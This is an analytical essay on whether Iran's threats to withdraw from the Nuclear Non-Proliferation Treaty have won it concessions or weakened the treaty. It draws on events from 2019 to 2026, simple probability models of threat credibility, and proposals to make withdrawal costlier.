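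Iran's threats to leave the NPT don't appear to explain why the American attempt to restore UN sanctions through snapback failed to win support in autumn 2020. *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that the Security Council's members, including those that held its presidency in August and September, rejected the attempt. They objected that the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal, an argument that didn't depend on the NPT threats. Iranian deputies weren't pressing the NPT threat at the time either. In August, dozens of them backed a motion to leave the nuclear deal if UN sanctions returned, according to Radio Farda's *Iran Lawmakers Propose Bill To Leave JCPOA If UN Reimposes Sanctions* (2020).

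### Did the threat stop a referral in 2020?

The strongest evidence that the threats helped Iran comes from January 2020. President Rouhani and Foreign Minister Zarif had warned that Iran could leave the treaty if the dispute was referred to the Security Council, and the E3 kept it away from the Council for more than five years. Some outsiders took the warning seriously. Afrasiabi and Entessar called an Iranian exit "impending" in the title of their article. Davenport wrote that a referral would probably collapse the nuclear deal, because Iran had threatened to leave both the deal and the NPT in response. On that view, the threat gave governments that wanted to keep the deal a stronger reason to avoid a referral.

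The main rival explanation is that the E3 never intended to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. When their ministers opened the dispute, they said they aimed to preserve the deal, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. Agence Europe reported that Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, told the press that the purpose of the procedure was "not to re-impose sanctions".

The E3's willingness to stay away from the Security Council seems to have depended on what Iran did with its centrifuges. About ten days after the three countries opened the dispute, The Wall Street Journal quoted unnamed European diplomats as saying that the E3 would not go to the Council as long as Iran restrained its nuclear expansion. Iran Times (2020), which relayed the report, noted that the diplomats did not say how much expansion they would tolerate. According to bne IntelliNews, French officials were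 worried that Iran might be able to make a weapon in about a year.

On 4 February, a reporter in Tehran told Borrell that Iran had "threatened with different options" and asked how the dispute could end. Borrell replied that all three governments insisted they were trying to keep the deal alive and give time for negotiation. He did not mention the NPT, but this proves little because diplomats seldom admit to giving way under a threat. Still, the reason he gave is enough to explain why the governments would allow more time, since a referral could have brought back the UN sanctions and destroyed the deal even if Iran had promised never to leave the treaty.

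Washington was also pressing the E3 to open the dispute. Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, then Germany's defence minister, confirmed that the United States had threatened a tariff on cars, which bne IntelliNews put at 25 per cent. The E3 denied that the threat was the reason they acted, but opening the dispute and then extending its deadlines indefinitely was a convenient way to respond to both Washington and Tehran.

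The E3 would probably have extended the deadlines even without Iran's threat, which gave them one more reason to do so. Their conduct in 2025 supports this reading. They no longer had a working deal to protect, and they restored the sanctions despite the same threat. The comparison is imperfect because by 2025 Iran had also enriched uranium to 60 per cent and shut out most inspectors, and the E3 were about to lose the power to trigger snapback. Still, if fear of an Iranian exit had been their main reason for holding back in 2020, it should have influenced them more in 2025 than it did.

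### Brewer's study of nuclear leverage

The other evidence that the threats helped Iran comes from 2024, when Washington advised Israel against bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Eric Brewer, a former counterproliferation director at the US National Security Council, discusses this episode in his 2026 study *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* He asks whether Iran tried to exploit its ability to build a bomb quickly, whether its leaders saw that ability as an asset or a liability, and whether it deterred anyone.

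Brewer's study covers the period from the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 to President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and he discusses the later strikes in his conclusion. He draws on Iranian statements and actions, press reports, published US intelligence assessments and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He acknowledges that it is hard to tell from open sources what Iranian leaders believed.

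In Brewer's account, Iran wanted to avoid censure at the IAEA and the return of UN sanctions, limit American and Israeli retaliation for attacks by its allied militias, and deter Israeli strikes on important sites inside Iran.

From October 2023 to spring 2024, Iran treated its nuclear capability as an asset. It sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in November 2023. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had already achieved "deterrence" without breaking any rules.

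Iran had some success in this phase. The United States declined to censure it at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, and discouraged the Europeans from doing so. Western diplomats told reporters that Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and escalating in the region. Militias also attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the Americans first hit back. But the Biden administration wanted to calm the region for its own reasons, which in Brewer's view made it an "easy target" for this kind of pressure. Its restraint ended after a militia killed three American soldiers in January 2024. The United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran made the militias there stop their attacks.

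In April, after Iran and Israel attacked each other directly, Iranian officials began openly threatening to build a bomb. Israel responded to Iran's missile and drone attack by striking only air-defence equipment near a nuclear site, and Brewer thinks Tehran may have credited its threats for the limited response.

From summer 2024, Iran's nuclear capability became a liability. The IAEA Board censured Iran in June, because the E3 were prepared to go ahead without Washington and Washington chose to join them. Israel then severely weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in October destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. These losses left Iran more dependent on its nuclear programme and less able to defend it.

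Iranian officials made fewer threats about a bomb and put more effort into diplomacy. Meanwhile, according to American and Israeli intelligence, Iranian scientists were quietly doing research that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb. US officials did not regard the research as a renewed weapons programme, but Brewer considers it a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

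Brewer concludes that Iran's nuclear programme "invited, rather than deterred, strategic attack". He attributes the failure to weak conventional forces and a programme advanced enough to alarm Iran's enemies but still vulnerable to bombing. He also thinks Israel may have doubted, correctly, that Iran would carry out its threats.

One case can't show how much each cause contributed. Israel had become more willing to take risks after October 2023 and might have attacked a less advanced programme too. Brewer's finding about the first phase is easier to accept because it resembles what happened in January 2020. In both cases the threat appeared to work on a government already inclined to hold back.

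### Threatening a bomb and threatening to leave

Most of Brewer's evidence concerns threats to expand the nuclear programme or build a weapon. He discusses leaving the NPT mainly in connection with October 2024, when Israel was preparing to retaliate for an Iranian missile attack. American leaders, fearing escalation, urged Israel to avoid Iran's nuclear and oil sites, and Israel did not strike the enrichment sites. In Brewer's account, escalation could have meant Iran retaliating, leaving the treaty or building a weapon.

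Fear of an exit may therefore have helped to protect Iran for a few months. There are several reasons not to give Iran's threats much credit for that:

- Exit was one of several dangers, and Brewer does not say how much it weighed with American officials.
- Eslami was playing down the idea of leaving that month. American officials had reason to worry because Iran had a legal right to leave and a large stock of enriched uranium, whatever its deputies were saying.
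- Israel held back mainly to avoid a rupture with Washington, in Brewer's view. It attacked eight months later, when a different president did not object.

Exit threats may work even though Iran's bomb threats failed. A state that says it may build a bomb gives its enemies a reason to strike before it can finish. Leaving the NPT is lawful and takes three months, so a threat to leave should be less provocative, though also less frightening. But the E3 treated Iran's exit threats in 2025 as evidence that its intentions were not peaceful, which suggests that governments distinguish the two kinds of threat less sharply than the law does.

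Iranian officials also made the mistake of being inconsistent about what would lead Iran to build a bomb or leave the treaty. Brewer found that some officials said Iran would build a bomb if its soil were attacked, others said it would do so if the Islamic Republic's existence were threatened, and one Revolutionary Guards officer said that even threats against nuclear sites might be enough. The threats to leave the treaty have been just as inconsistent. In July 2026, a committee spokesman named an American attack as the trigger, and in August he named economic pressure. An adversary that can't tell which actions would trigger a threat can't be sure of avoiding them. It may also notice that it has already taken several of the actions Iran named, and that Iran didn't follow through.

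### What an empty threat costs

A simple calculation shows how fast a threat can lose credibility. Suppose observers see a 40% chance that Iran is the type of state that might leave the NPT and a 60% chance that it never would. Suppose also that the type that might leave does so half the time when another government crosses a line it has set.

Now someone crosses the line and Iran stays. Either Iran might have left but stayed this time, which had a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or it is the type that never leaves, which had a probability of 0.6. The chance that Iran is the type that might leave is now

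0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

Repeating the calculation from 0.25 gives the result of a second crossing, and so on.

| Lines crossed without an exit | Chance that Iran is the type that might leave | Chance that it leaves next time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Two | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Three | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Suppose also that an Iranian exit would do the other side 100 units of harm, that pressing Iran would bring it 10 units of benefit, and that Iran never leaves unless pressed. At first, the expected harm from pressing is 20, which exceeds the benefit, so the other side holds back. After one empty threat the expected harm is 12.5, still more than the benefit. After two it is about 7, and pressing becomes worthwhile.

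Iran's adversaries clearly crossed one of its lines when UN sanctions returned in September 2025, since Iranian diplomats had named that step in advance. The IAEA Board's report to the Security Council in September 2026 counts as another under the simplest version of Zarif's warning. The American strikes of July 2026 count if the spokesman who threatened to leave the treaty that day meant any attack. The failed American snapback of 2020 should not count, because Iran and Europe agreed that the sanctions had not returned. A strict observer would therefore stop at 0.25, and a harsh one would go down to 0.08.

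Iranian officials usually said that Iran "could" or "may" leave the treaty. This hedging protected Iran's credibility when a line was crossed and it stayed in, but it also made the threats weak from the start. If the type that might leave does so only one time in ten, staying in lowers the probability that Iran is that type only from 0.4 to 0.375, and the initial chance of an exit would have been only 0.04.

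By March 2026 some American analysts openly dismissed the threats. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, collected its analysts' reactions in *Iran Revives Threat to Withdraw From Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). One analyst, Behnam Ben Taleblu, said that this was not Iran's first threat to leave and "certainly won't be the last". He regarded talk of a change in Iran's nuclear posture as a way to scare Western governments away from economic and military pressure.

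Richard Goldberg thought the threat had perhaps carried more weight before Israel and the United States damaged Iran's nuclear capacity. His point is about the harm an exit would do, not whether Iran would actually leave. That harm could still be large, since Iran may have enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs.

Their colleague Andrea Stricker did address what should happen if Iran left, saying the United States and Israel would have to destroy its enriched uranium and any remaining nuclear assets, including a possible enrichment plant at Pickaxe Mountain. They would also have to keep weakening the government until a leader emerged who would reverse the decision, she said. None of the three suggested offering Iran anything to stay. They don't speak for the US government, but Iran has to persuade people who share their views.

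### Why past restraint may mislead

The calculation is based on Iran's interests staying the same throughout. That is reasonable for the sanctions disputes, but each attack changes those interests, and a government that chose to stay in the treaty in 2025 may leave after another war.

Suppose one empty threat has lowered the probability that Iran is a state that might leave from 0.4 to 0.25. If an attack then has a one-in-three chance of turning a state that would never leave into one that might, the probability rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, so a single attack could more than undo the effect of the empty threat.

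Several writers think the attacks have strengthened the case for nuclear weapons. Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026), in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, cite Trump's threat of 7 April 2026 to destroy Iran's "civilization" and argue that any country in that position would want its own nuclear deterrent. An article in War on the Rocks similarly predicts that the 2026 war will strengthen the idea that only nuclear weapons can deter strategic attacks. Ali Khamenei, whose religious edict was an obstacle to building a bomb, is also dead.

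Khamenei may have been less opposed to leaving the treaty than his record suggests. A 2026 book by Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian ambassador and nuclear negotiator, describes a meeting with Zarif in New York on 29 April 2019. According to AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, the book describes a proposal that Iran suspend its NPT commitments while opening direct talks with Trump. A headline on Asr-e Iran, an Iranian news site that AGSI links to, says Khamenei accepted an exit but refused the talks.

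If that is right, the threats of 2019 and 2020 were less of a bluff than they seemed, and observers should have started with a probability above 0.4. But the story is a recollection published seven years later, and Khamenei never gave the order. It also describes an odd bargaining position, since leaving the treaty without talks would have left Iran with no one to bargain with.

In November 2024 Jamie Kwong and Nicole Grajewski wrote that a direct attack on Iran's nuclear facilities could lead it to leave the treaty or threaten to, according to an extract in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 11/5/24* (2024). Iran has since suffered two bombing campaigns and has threatened to leave, but has not left. Governments can reasonably discount a new Iranian threat over sanctions. They should be much less confident in discounting a threat tied to another war, because Iran's new leadership has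 not yet had to decide what to do after one.

### Staying in and keeping inspectors out

Iran has shut inspectors out of the bombed sites while remaining a member of the treaty, which already gives it much of the practical benefit of withdrawal. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst at LUISS University in Rome, told DW that this position may be more useful to Tehran than a formal exit. Other governments can't be sure what Iran has or what it intends, and Iran has not openly left the non-proliferation system. Leaving would turn "a dispute over compliance into an explicit declaration of intent", he said.

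Behrooz Bayat, the former IAEA consultant, expects other governments to assume almost automatically that a withdrawal means Iran wants a nuclear weapon or the option to build one. Political and economic pressure would rise sharply, and the risk of attack might too. The three-month notice period would add to that risk by giving Israel and the United States a deadline to act. Barring inspectors from a building takes effect the same day, so it sets no such deadline.

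Bayat warned about cooperation with Russia at the Bushehr power plant because treaty membership provides the legal and political framework through which countries without nuclear weapons obtain civilian nuclear technology. If Iran left, lawyers would have to assess each existing agreement separately. Restricting inspections elsewhere has not had that effect, partly because Iran has continued to let inspectors into Bushehr.

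Restrictions on inspectors are also easier to trade away than a withdrawal notice. Iran can ask for something in return each time it readmits inspectors to a site, but it could offer to retract a withdrawal notice only once, within three months of giving it.

Iran's strategy of keeping the state of its uranium ambiguous led the IAEA Board to report it to the Security Council. With inspectors already shut out, Iran also has less left to threaten. Nor did the ambiguity prevent the United States and Israel from attacking in February 2026, when inspectors had been unable to verify the uranium for eight months. A government that is unsure about a rival's uranium may become cautious, but it may also decide to bomb the places where the uranium might be.

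Bayat thinks the repeated threats are more useful to Tehran as diplomatic leverage than as a policy it means to pursue. Rahman Ghahremanpour, a Tehran-based analyst, likewise believes Iran talks of leaving mainly to win concessions from Washington and particularly from European governments. He expects other states to examine any use of Article X closely, as they did North Korea's. Both men are probably right about Iran's interests, but American and European officials can reason the same way. If leaving is plainly worse for Iran than staying and restricting inspections, a threat to leave should not frighten officials who recognize this.

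North Korea won the Agreed Framework by offering to freeze its plutonium production. Iran could similarly trade access to its uranium without mentioning the treaty, and it moved in that direction in September 2026 when it offered to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

### The Iranian case for leaving

Many Iranians think membership is not worth keeping. In late March 2026, during the war, foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei asked what benefit there was in a treaty whose "bullying parties" denied Iran its rights and attacked its nuclear facilities, FDD reported. In September, deputies pressing for a fast exit bill argued that membership would "bring nothing but losses", according to *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026).

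People with more power than the deputies have also made the argument. In August Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that belonging to the NPT and the IAEA did nothing to prevent an American attack. He added that the world had seen an atomic bomb was more effective than "hundreds of F-35s", AGSI reports. By November, calls to reconsider membership were also coming from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, according to Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026).

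Mousavian has set out the case in most detail. Two days before the June 2025 war ended, in *After US attack, Iran could reconsider its nuclear strategy* (2025), he wrote that in Tehran's eyes the treaty had proved to be harmful as well as worthless. Mousavian (2026), in *War on Iran has triggered a fundamental crisis of trust*, lists the lessons he thinks Iran has drawn:

- Compliance did not bring security. Iran accepted more monitoring than any other state and still suffered sanctions, sabotage and air strikes.
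- Openness made Iran more vulnerable, because inspections revealed the sites and people that its enemies later attacked. He writes that Israel is believed to have killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in its June 2025 campaign.
- The IAEA's reports gave other governments a justification for sanctions and force.
- North Korea's experience suggests that a deterrent protects a state better than a treaty does.

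The IAEA Board found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three sites, so its compliance was less complete than Mousavian implies. He also does not show that the attackers learned much from inspectors rather than from their own spies. Iranian politicians have accused inspectors of espionage, but Mousavian leaves open whether they are right.

His main point is harder to dismiss, because Iran was a member, with inspectors in the country, when Israel attacked in June 2025. But the attack shows only that membership failed to prevent it, not that Iran would have been safer outside the treaty without a bomb. Brewer's study suggests that Israel struck because Iran was moving closer to a bomb. Membership may also have discouraged attacks in earlier years, when American presidents still preferred inspections to bombing, but nobody can know how many.

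The argument that membership is worthless to Iran whatever anyone else does is awkward as a bargaining position, because it gives other governments no reason to make concessions to keep Iran in the treaty. But the complaint about security points to something they could offer. A credible promise not to attack inspected sites would give Iran a reason to stay in and let the inspectors back. The 2025 law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA included a similar demand, but the exit bills, as reported, did not.

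## What the threats have done to the treaty

Iran's threats to leave the NPT have won it little since 2020, but they may have weakened the treaty. Any such harm is hard to trace to the threats because other events in the same years could also have led other governments to expect less from membership. Iran cut back inspections from February 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed inspected nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026.

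### Telling the causes apart

If Iran's threats weakened the treaty, other members with grievances of their own should have begun threatening to leave after April 2019, when Zarif first raised the idea in public. If the loss of inspections weakened it, other members should have started turning inspectors away. If the attacks on Iran weakened it, the damage should appear only after June 2025, mostly among governments that fear an attack themselves or had counted on membership to prevent one.

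| Possible cause | Began | What other members would then do | What they have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit threats | April 2019 | Threaten to leave over their own disputes | None has given notice |
| Reduced inspections | February 2021 | Drop the Additional Protocol or bar inspectors | More states apply the protocol than in 2018 |
| Attacks on nuclear sites | June 2025 | Look for protection outside the treaty | Several debate nuclear weapons, mostly for other reasons |

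The 22 months before February 2021 are the most useful period for judging the threats, because Iran was talking about leaving but still admitting inspectors, and no state had openly attacked its nuclear sites. No other member gave notice of withdrawal in that time, but 22 months is a short time for a tactic to spread. Since June 2025, the threats, the limits on inspections and the attacks have all been affecting the treaty at once.

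The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the closing session of the review conference in May 2026. The American representative condemned Iran's enrichment and its refusal to give the IAEA access, the British representative condemned two decades of poor cooperation with inspectors, and Iran's representative condemned the attacks. In this summary, none of them mentioned Iran's threats to leave. The E3 did cite the threats in August 2025 as a reason to doubt Iran's peaceful intentions, but that was a judgement about Iran and not about the treaty.

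### Paying a member to stay

A state that wins sanctions relief by threatening to leave the NPT gets an extra benefit for a promise it has already made. Members that never threaten to leave get nothing extra, which gives them a reason to try the same tactic.

The harm from conceding to one state's threat to leave depends on how many other members would then make the same threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other governments would lose 40 if a state left but could keep it in with concessions worth 10, a saving of 30. Suppose also that ten other members could make the same threat, and that conceding makes each of them more likely to demand 10 for itself. If that likelihood rises by 5 percentage points, the expected additional concessions are worth 10 × 0.05 × 10 = 5, and conceding is still worthwhile. If it rises by 30 points, they are worth 30, which brings the total to 40 and eliminates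 the gain.

So far, the use of withdrawal threats as leverage seems to have spread little. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal led to a promise of two reactors and years of oil, far more than Iran has won, yet no other member has given notice since. Iran adopted the tactic, but sanctions returned in 2025 anyway, which gives other members little reason to copy it.

### Saudi Arabia and other possible hedgers

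The erosion argument is also that neighbours will prepare for a treaty that no longer restrains Iran. Kwong wrote that an Iranian withdrawal could give others "a reason—or excuse" to abandon their own obligations, and that a series of withdrawals would undermine the whole system. Ghazala Yasmin Jalil (2026), a researcher at the Institute of Strategic Studies in Islamabad, predicts that Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan might reconsider their position. But Kwong was describing an actual withdrawal, and Jalil was describing an Iranian decision to build a bomb, so a threat that Iran doesn't carry out should have a much weaker effect.

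Saudi Arabia has also publicly tied its own pursuit of a nuclear bomb to Iran getting one. In March 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". In September 2023 he told Fox News that if Iran got one, "we have to get one". He made the first statement before the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and a year before Zarif's remark, so Iran's exit threats can't have prompted it.

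What Saudi Arabia has done since then points in several directions:

- In 2024 it gave up an arrangement that had exempted it from most routine IAEA inspections, so it now accepts more scrutiny than it did when Iran's threats began.
- In January 2025 its energy minister said that the kingdom would enrich uranium. The NPT allows this under inspection, but it would bring Saudi Arabia closer to the ability to make a bomb.
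- In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. The signing came eight days after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Qatar, although the two governments had been discussing a pact for much longer.

The kingdom appears to be hedging, but it is doing so inside the treaty. The timing of the pact fits the attacks at least as well as it fits any Iranian statement about Article X.

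Outside the Middle East, the countries that talk about getting nuclear weapons are mostly American allies. Perkovich (2026), in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, names South Korea, Japan, Poland, Germany and Turkey as states that might want them, and thinks they worry less about an American attack than about America failing to defend them. In March 2025 Polish prime minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should look at options related to nuclear weapons. Pugwash (2026), an international movement of scientists, included a chapter on the nuclear debate in the Nordic countries in its report for the 2026 conference. Russia and doubts about Washington are the obvious causes of those debates. South Koreans were also talking about leaving the treaty before Iran was. In 2013 Chung Mong-joon, a senior member of parliament, told a conference in Washington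 that North Korea's weapons might justify using Article X.

Exits from arms treaties can spread when several states fear the same neighbour. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because of Russia. None of them gave notice of leaving the NPT. Hanson (2026), reporting on that year's NPT review conference, lists withdrawal by disillusioned states among the NPT's possible futures, alongside modest reform, fragmentation, and a shift of support to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

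### The case for an exit that states can use

In "Exiting Treaties" (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945 and set out the general defence of exit clauses. In his account, an exit clause works like insurance. A government that can't foresee the burdens a treaty will impose may refuse to join, or insist on weak terms, if it can never leave. An exit clause lets it promise more. But an easy exit also tempts members to leave, or threaten to, whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient. Notice periods and compulsory explanations are a compromise, since they slow down opportunists while still letting members leave.

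Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to the NPT in "Loosening the Ties that Bind" (2001). In the 1960s negotiations, the United States wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. West Germany and Italy resisted because they could not yet tell how the treaty would affect their security and their nuclear industries. The 25-year term let them find out before committing permanently. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) examines a random sample of more than 200 agreements and finds that their exit clauses and time limits were designed just as deliberately.

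The parties gave up the time limit in 1995, so Article X is now the only way out of the treaty. Nearly every state has joined, so the right to withdraw is less useful for attracting members, but it still has some benefits to weigh against the harm from threats to leave. Governments are still deciding whether to accept further obligations, such as the Additional Protocol, and may be more willing to do so if they can leave. A state that felt trapped might also cheat in secret, while an open threat at least gives other states warning and time to respond.

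Defenders can add that threatening to leave a treaty implies that it is binding. Iran has never claimed that it could build a bomb as a member, and it continues to rely on the treaty's text. Press TV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that Iran's envoy defended the country's right to nuclear energy at the UN General Assembly in October 2026. About a week later, Mohsen Rezaei suggested that Iran might leave. Iran would have little reason to do either if it thought the treaty was worthless.

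But Iran respects the treaty's text unevenly. It insists on its Article IV rights while treating its Article III inspection duties as impossible to perform at the sites that matter most.

### Membership has held, but it is a crude measure

Iran's threats have not so far started a run of withdrawals. More than seven years after Zarif's remark, the United Nations still counts 191 parties to the treaty. That figure normally includes North Korea, whose withdrawal other members do not recognise as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

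Other members have also accepted more inspection. In a joint paper submitted to the review conference in March 2026 and published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, twelve countries reported that 144 states were applying additional protocols. The number was below 140 in 2018. The twelve called a safeguards agreement combined with the protocol the current international standard for verification. They included four of the five countries on Perkovich's list of possible hedgers (Japan, Poland, Germany and Türkiye) and the United Arab Emirates, which has more reason than most to fear an Iranian bomb. Governments preparing to leave the treaty would gain little by campaigning for stricter inspections, though defence ministries can plan something different from what diplomats write.

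Defenders of Article X can't claim all of this as proof that exit threats are harmless. States may stay because leaving would endanger their trade, alliances or security, even if they trust the treaty less than they did. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but their follow-through has been weak. The number of members would not reflect that kind of damage, nor does it reflect most of what has happened in Iran, which still counts as a party although the IAEA has lost track of its enriched uranium.

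On this evidence, the loss of inspections has done the clearest damage, because the treaty no longer serves its main function in Iran, where other countries need it most. The threats themselves have had little visible effect on other members.

### Who broke the bargain

Perkovich puts most of the blame on Washington. He argues that President Trump damaged the foundation of the non-proliferation system by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. The withdrawal broke no NPT rule, but in his view the deal had solved the Iranian problem as the treaty intended, by rewarding a state for accepting limits. The deal let Iran keep a closely monitored enrichment programme, which also gave it some leverage against anyone who broke the terms.

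Once the deal was gone, the US, Israeli and Gulf governments could pursue aims that the NPT does not cover, such as changing Iran's government or stopping its support for armed groups. By April 2026, Perkovich writes, Israel and the United States were in effect demanding unconditional surrender. He thinks the war ended bargaining between enemies, which the NPT depends on.

He does not accept the popular lesson that any state wanting to avoid attack should get a bomb. Libya could not have made one. North Korea had its plutonium before anyone could stop it, and it could devastate Seoul. Ukraine, he argues, would have risked a Russian attack if it had tried to keep the Soviet weapons on its soil. He concludes that for enemies of the United States or Israel, seeking a bomb leads to sanctions, sabotage and eventually bombing. If he is right, the war may discourage some governments from developing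 nuclear weapons while convincing them that the treaty offers no protection.

The United States replies that Iran did the damage. At the end of the 2026 conference, the US representative called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator". Perkovich concedes part of this, writing that Iran's secret work broke its safeguards agreement and that there are "no saints in this history". The undeclared activities behind the IAEA Board's 2025 finding ended in the early 2000s, long before Trump took office, so his withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal can't explain them.

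The American exit from the 2015 nuclear deal can help explain Iran's later actions. Iran exceeded the deal's uranium limit only in mid-2019, more than a year after that exit, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The two sides are therefore partly talking about different breaches. Iran had earlier concealed nuclear work and also shut inspectors out, while the United States abandoned the deal that had given inspectors their best access.

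What the treaty allows is also disputed. In "Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?" (*Washington Examiner*, 2026), the risk analyst Samir Tata quotes the 1968 Senate testimony of William Foster, the chief American negotiator of the NPT. Foster said that neither enriching uranium nor stockpiling it for a peaceful programme would violate Article II "so long as these activities were safeguarded under Article III". Tata uses this to argue that Trump has rejected his own country's reading of the treaty. But Foster's condition also helps Trump's side, because the IAEA can no longer verify Iran's stockpile.

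Iran's threats to leave the treaty play almost no part in this dispute. Perkovich mentions withdrawal only when he asks whether Washington would punish its own allies for attempting it.

### Attempts to make leaving costlier

Governments began looking for ways to discourage withdrawal soon after North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. In 2004 an expert panel set up by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended that any notice of withdrawal should lead to an immediate check on whether the state had kept its obligations, ordered by the Security Council if necessary. The European Union took its own proposals to the 2005 review conference, which ended without substantive agreement.

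The Security Council went furthest in September 2009, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1887 at a meeting that President Barack Obama chaired. The resolution deals with withdrawal in four ways:

- **A prompt response.** The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the events that the state gave as its reasons.
- **Liability.** It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
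- **Return of supplies.** It encouraged exporters to demand a right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer left its safeguards agreement or the IAEA Board found it in noncompliance.
- **Continuing safeguards.** It urged exporters to require that inspections of whatever they had supplied would go on even if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement.

None of these would stop a determined state. States were already liable under general treaty law, and the resolution attached no penalty to that liability. The clauses on exports asked suppliers to change their contracts but did not require it. Some suppliers already had strict terms. American law, for instance, requires nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right of return, and in 2005 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, called for fallback safeguards in case the IAEA could no longer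 inspect.

Such terms would have little effect on Iran. It built its own centrifuges, based on designs it bought through the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so no legitimate supplier can ask for them back. The main foreign-supplied plant is the Bushehr power station, which worries other governments far less than Iran's enriched uranium.

The most persistent advocates of these ideas are the Vienna Group of Ten, which despite its name has eleven members, including Australia, Canada, Ireland and Sweden. Its 2024 working paper, published by the United Nations, says that withdrawal could amount to a threat to international peace and security. The group wants everything a state acquired for peaceful purposes while in the treaty to remain under safeguards after it leaves. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists a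 paper by the group under the same title, and the organization lists another from 2025.

One of the group's principles is that other governments should make every diplomatic effort to change the departing state's mind, "including by addressing its legitimate security needs". That is sensible advice in a crisis, but it also means that any member with a security grievance can get attention by giving notice of withdrawal. A threatened state such as Iran might be more attracted by this than discouraged by the rest of the paper.

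Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, have been the main opponents of new conditions on withdrawal, with Iran and Egypt prominent among them. They argue that Article X already sets the conditions for leaving and that adding more would change the treaty without formally amending it. They also object to new duties for states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. At the 2010 review conference, the president's summary included the competing views on withdrawal, but the action plan that all the parties accepted left the subject out.

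The objection about rewriting the treaty is partly right. Declaring that a state remains liable for breaches it committed before withdrawing only restates the law, but requiring inspections after withdrawal would create a new obligation, since Iran's safeguards agreement lapses with its membership. The nuclear powers also have their own exit rights to protect. The United States used a nearly identical clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its agreement with Russia limiting missile defences. Washington would have found it awkward to argue that other governments may review a state's judgement of its own supreme interests.

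Formal amendment is close to impossible in any case. Article VIII of the NPT requires approval by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party then sitting on the IAEA Board. Even an amendment that entered into force would bind only the states that ratified it. A government thinking of leaving could decline to ratify, so the new rule would not bind the states it was meant for. Supporters of such a rule have therefore relied on Security Council resolutions, export contracts and review conference documents, the last of which need consensus.

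Stiffer consequences for leaving the treaty would also do nothing about a state that stays in and shuts out inspectors, and could even make that option more appealing. The Vienna Group's principles likewise barely address the case of a member that wants to leave because other governments have bombed its inspected sites.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The 2026 review conference was a chance to settle some of this. A United Nations description of the meeting had listed "measures to address withdrawal from the Treaty" among the expected topics. The first two drafts of the final document seem to have contained a short section on Article X, according to *NPT 2026 DRAFT OUTCOME DOCUMENT*, an unverified machine-made comparison. It does not give the section's wording. The UN's account of the last draft lists its themes as disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review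 process, but does not mention withdrawal.

Conference president Do Hung Viet of Vietnam had cut the text heavily to try to reach agreement. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *One Day To Go* that the 21 May version had 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93 in the previous version. The shorter text also dropped a call for a diplomatic solution with Iran and stated instead that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

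That sentence became the main obstacle. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. In substance, the sentence only repeated what Article II requires of Iran, but it singled out Iran and left out the states that had bombed it. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and never put the document forward for adoption.

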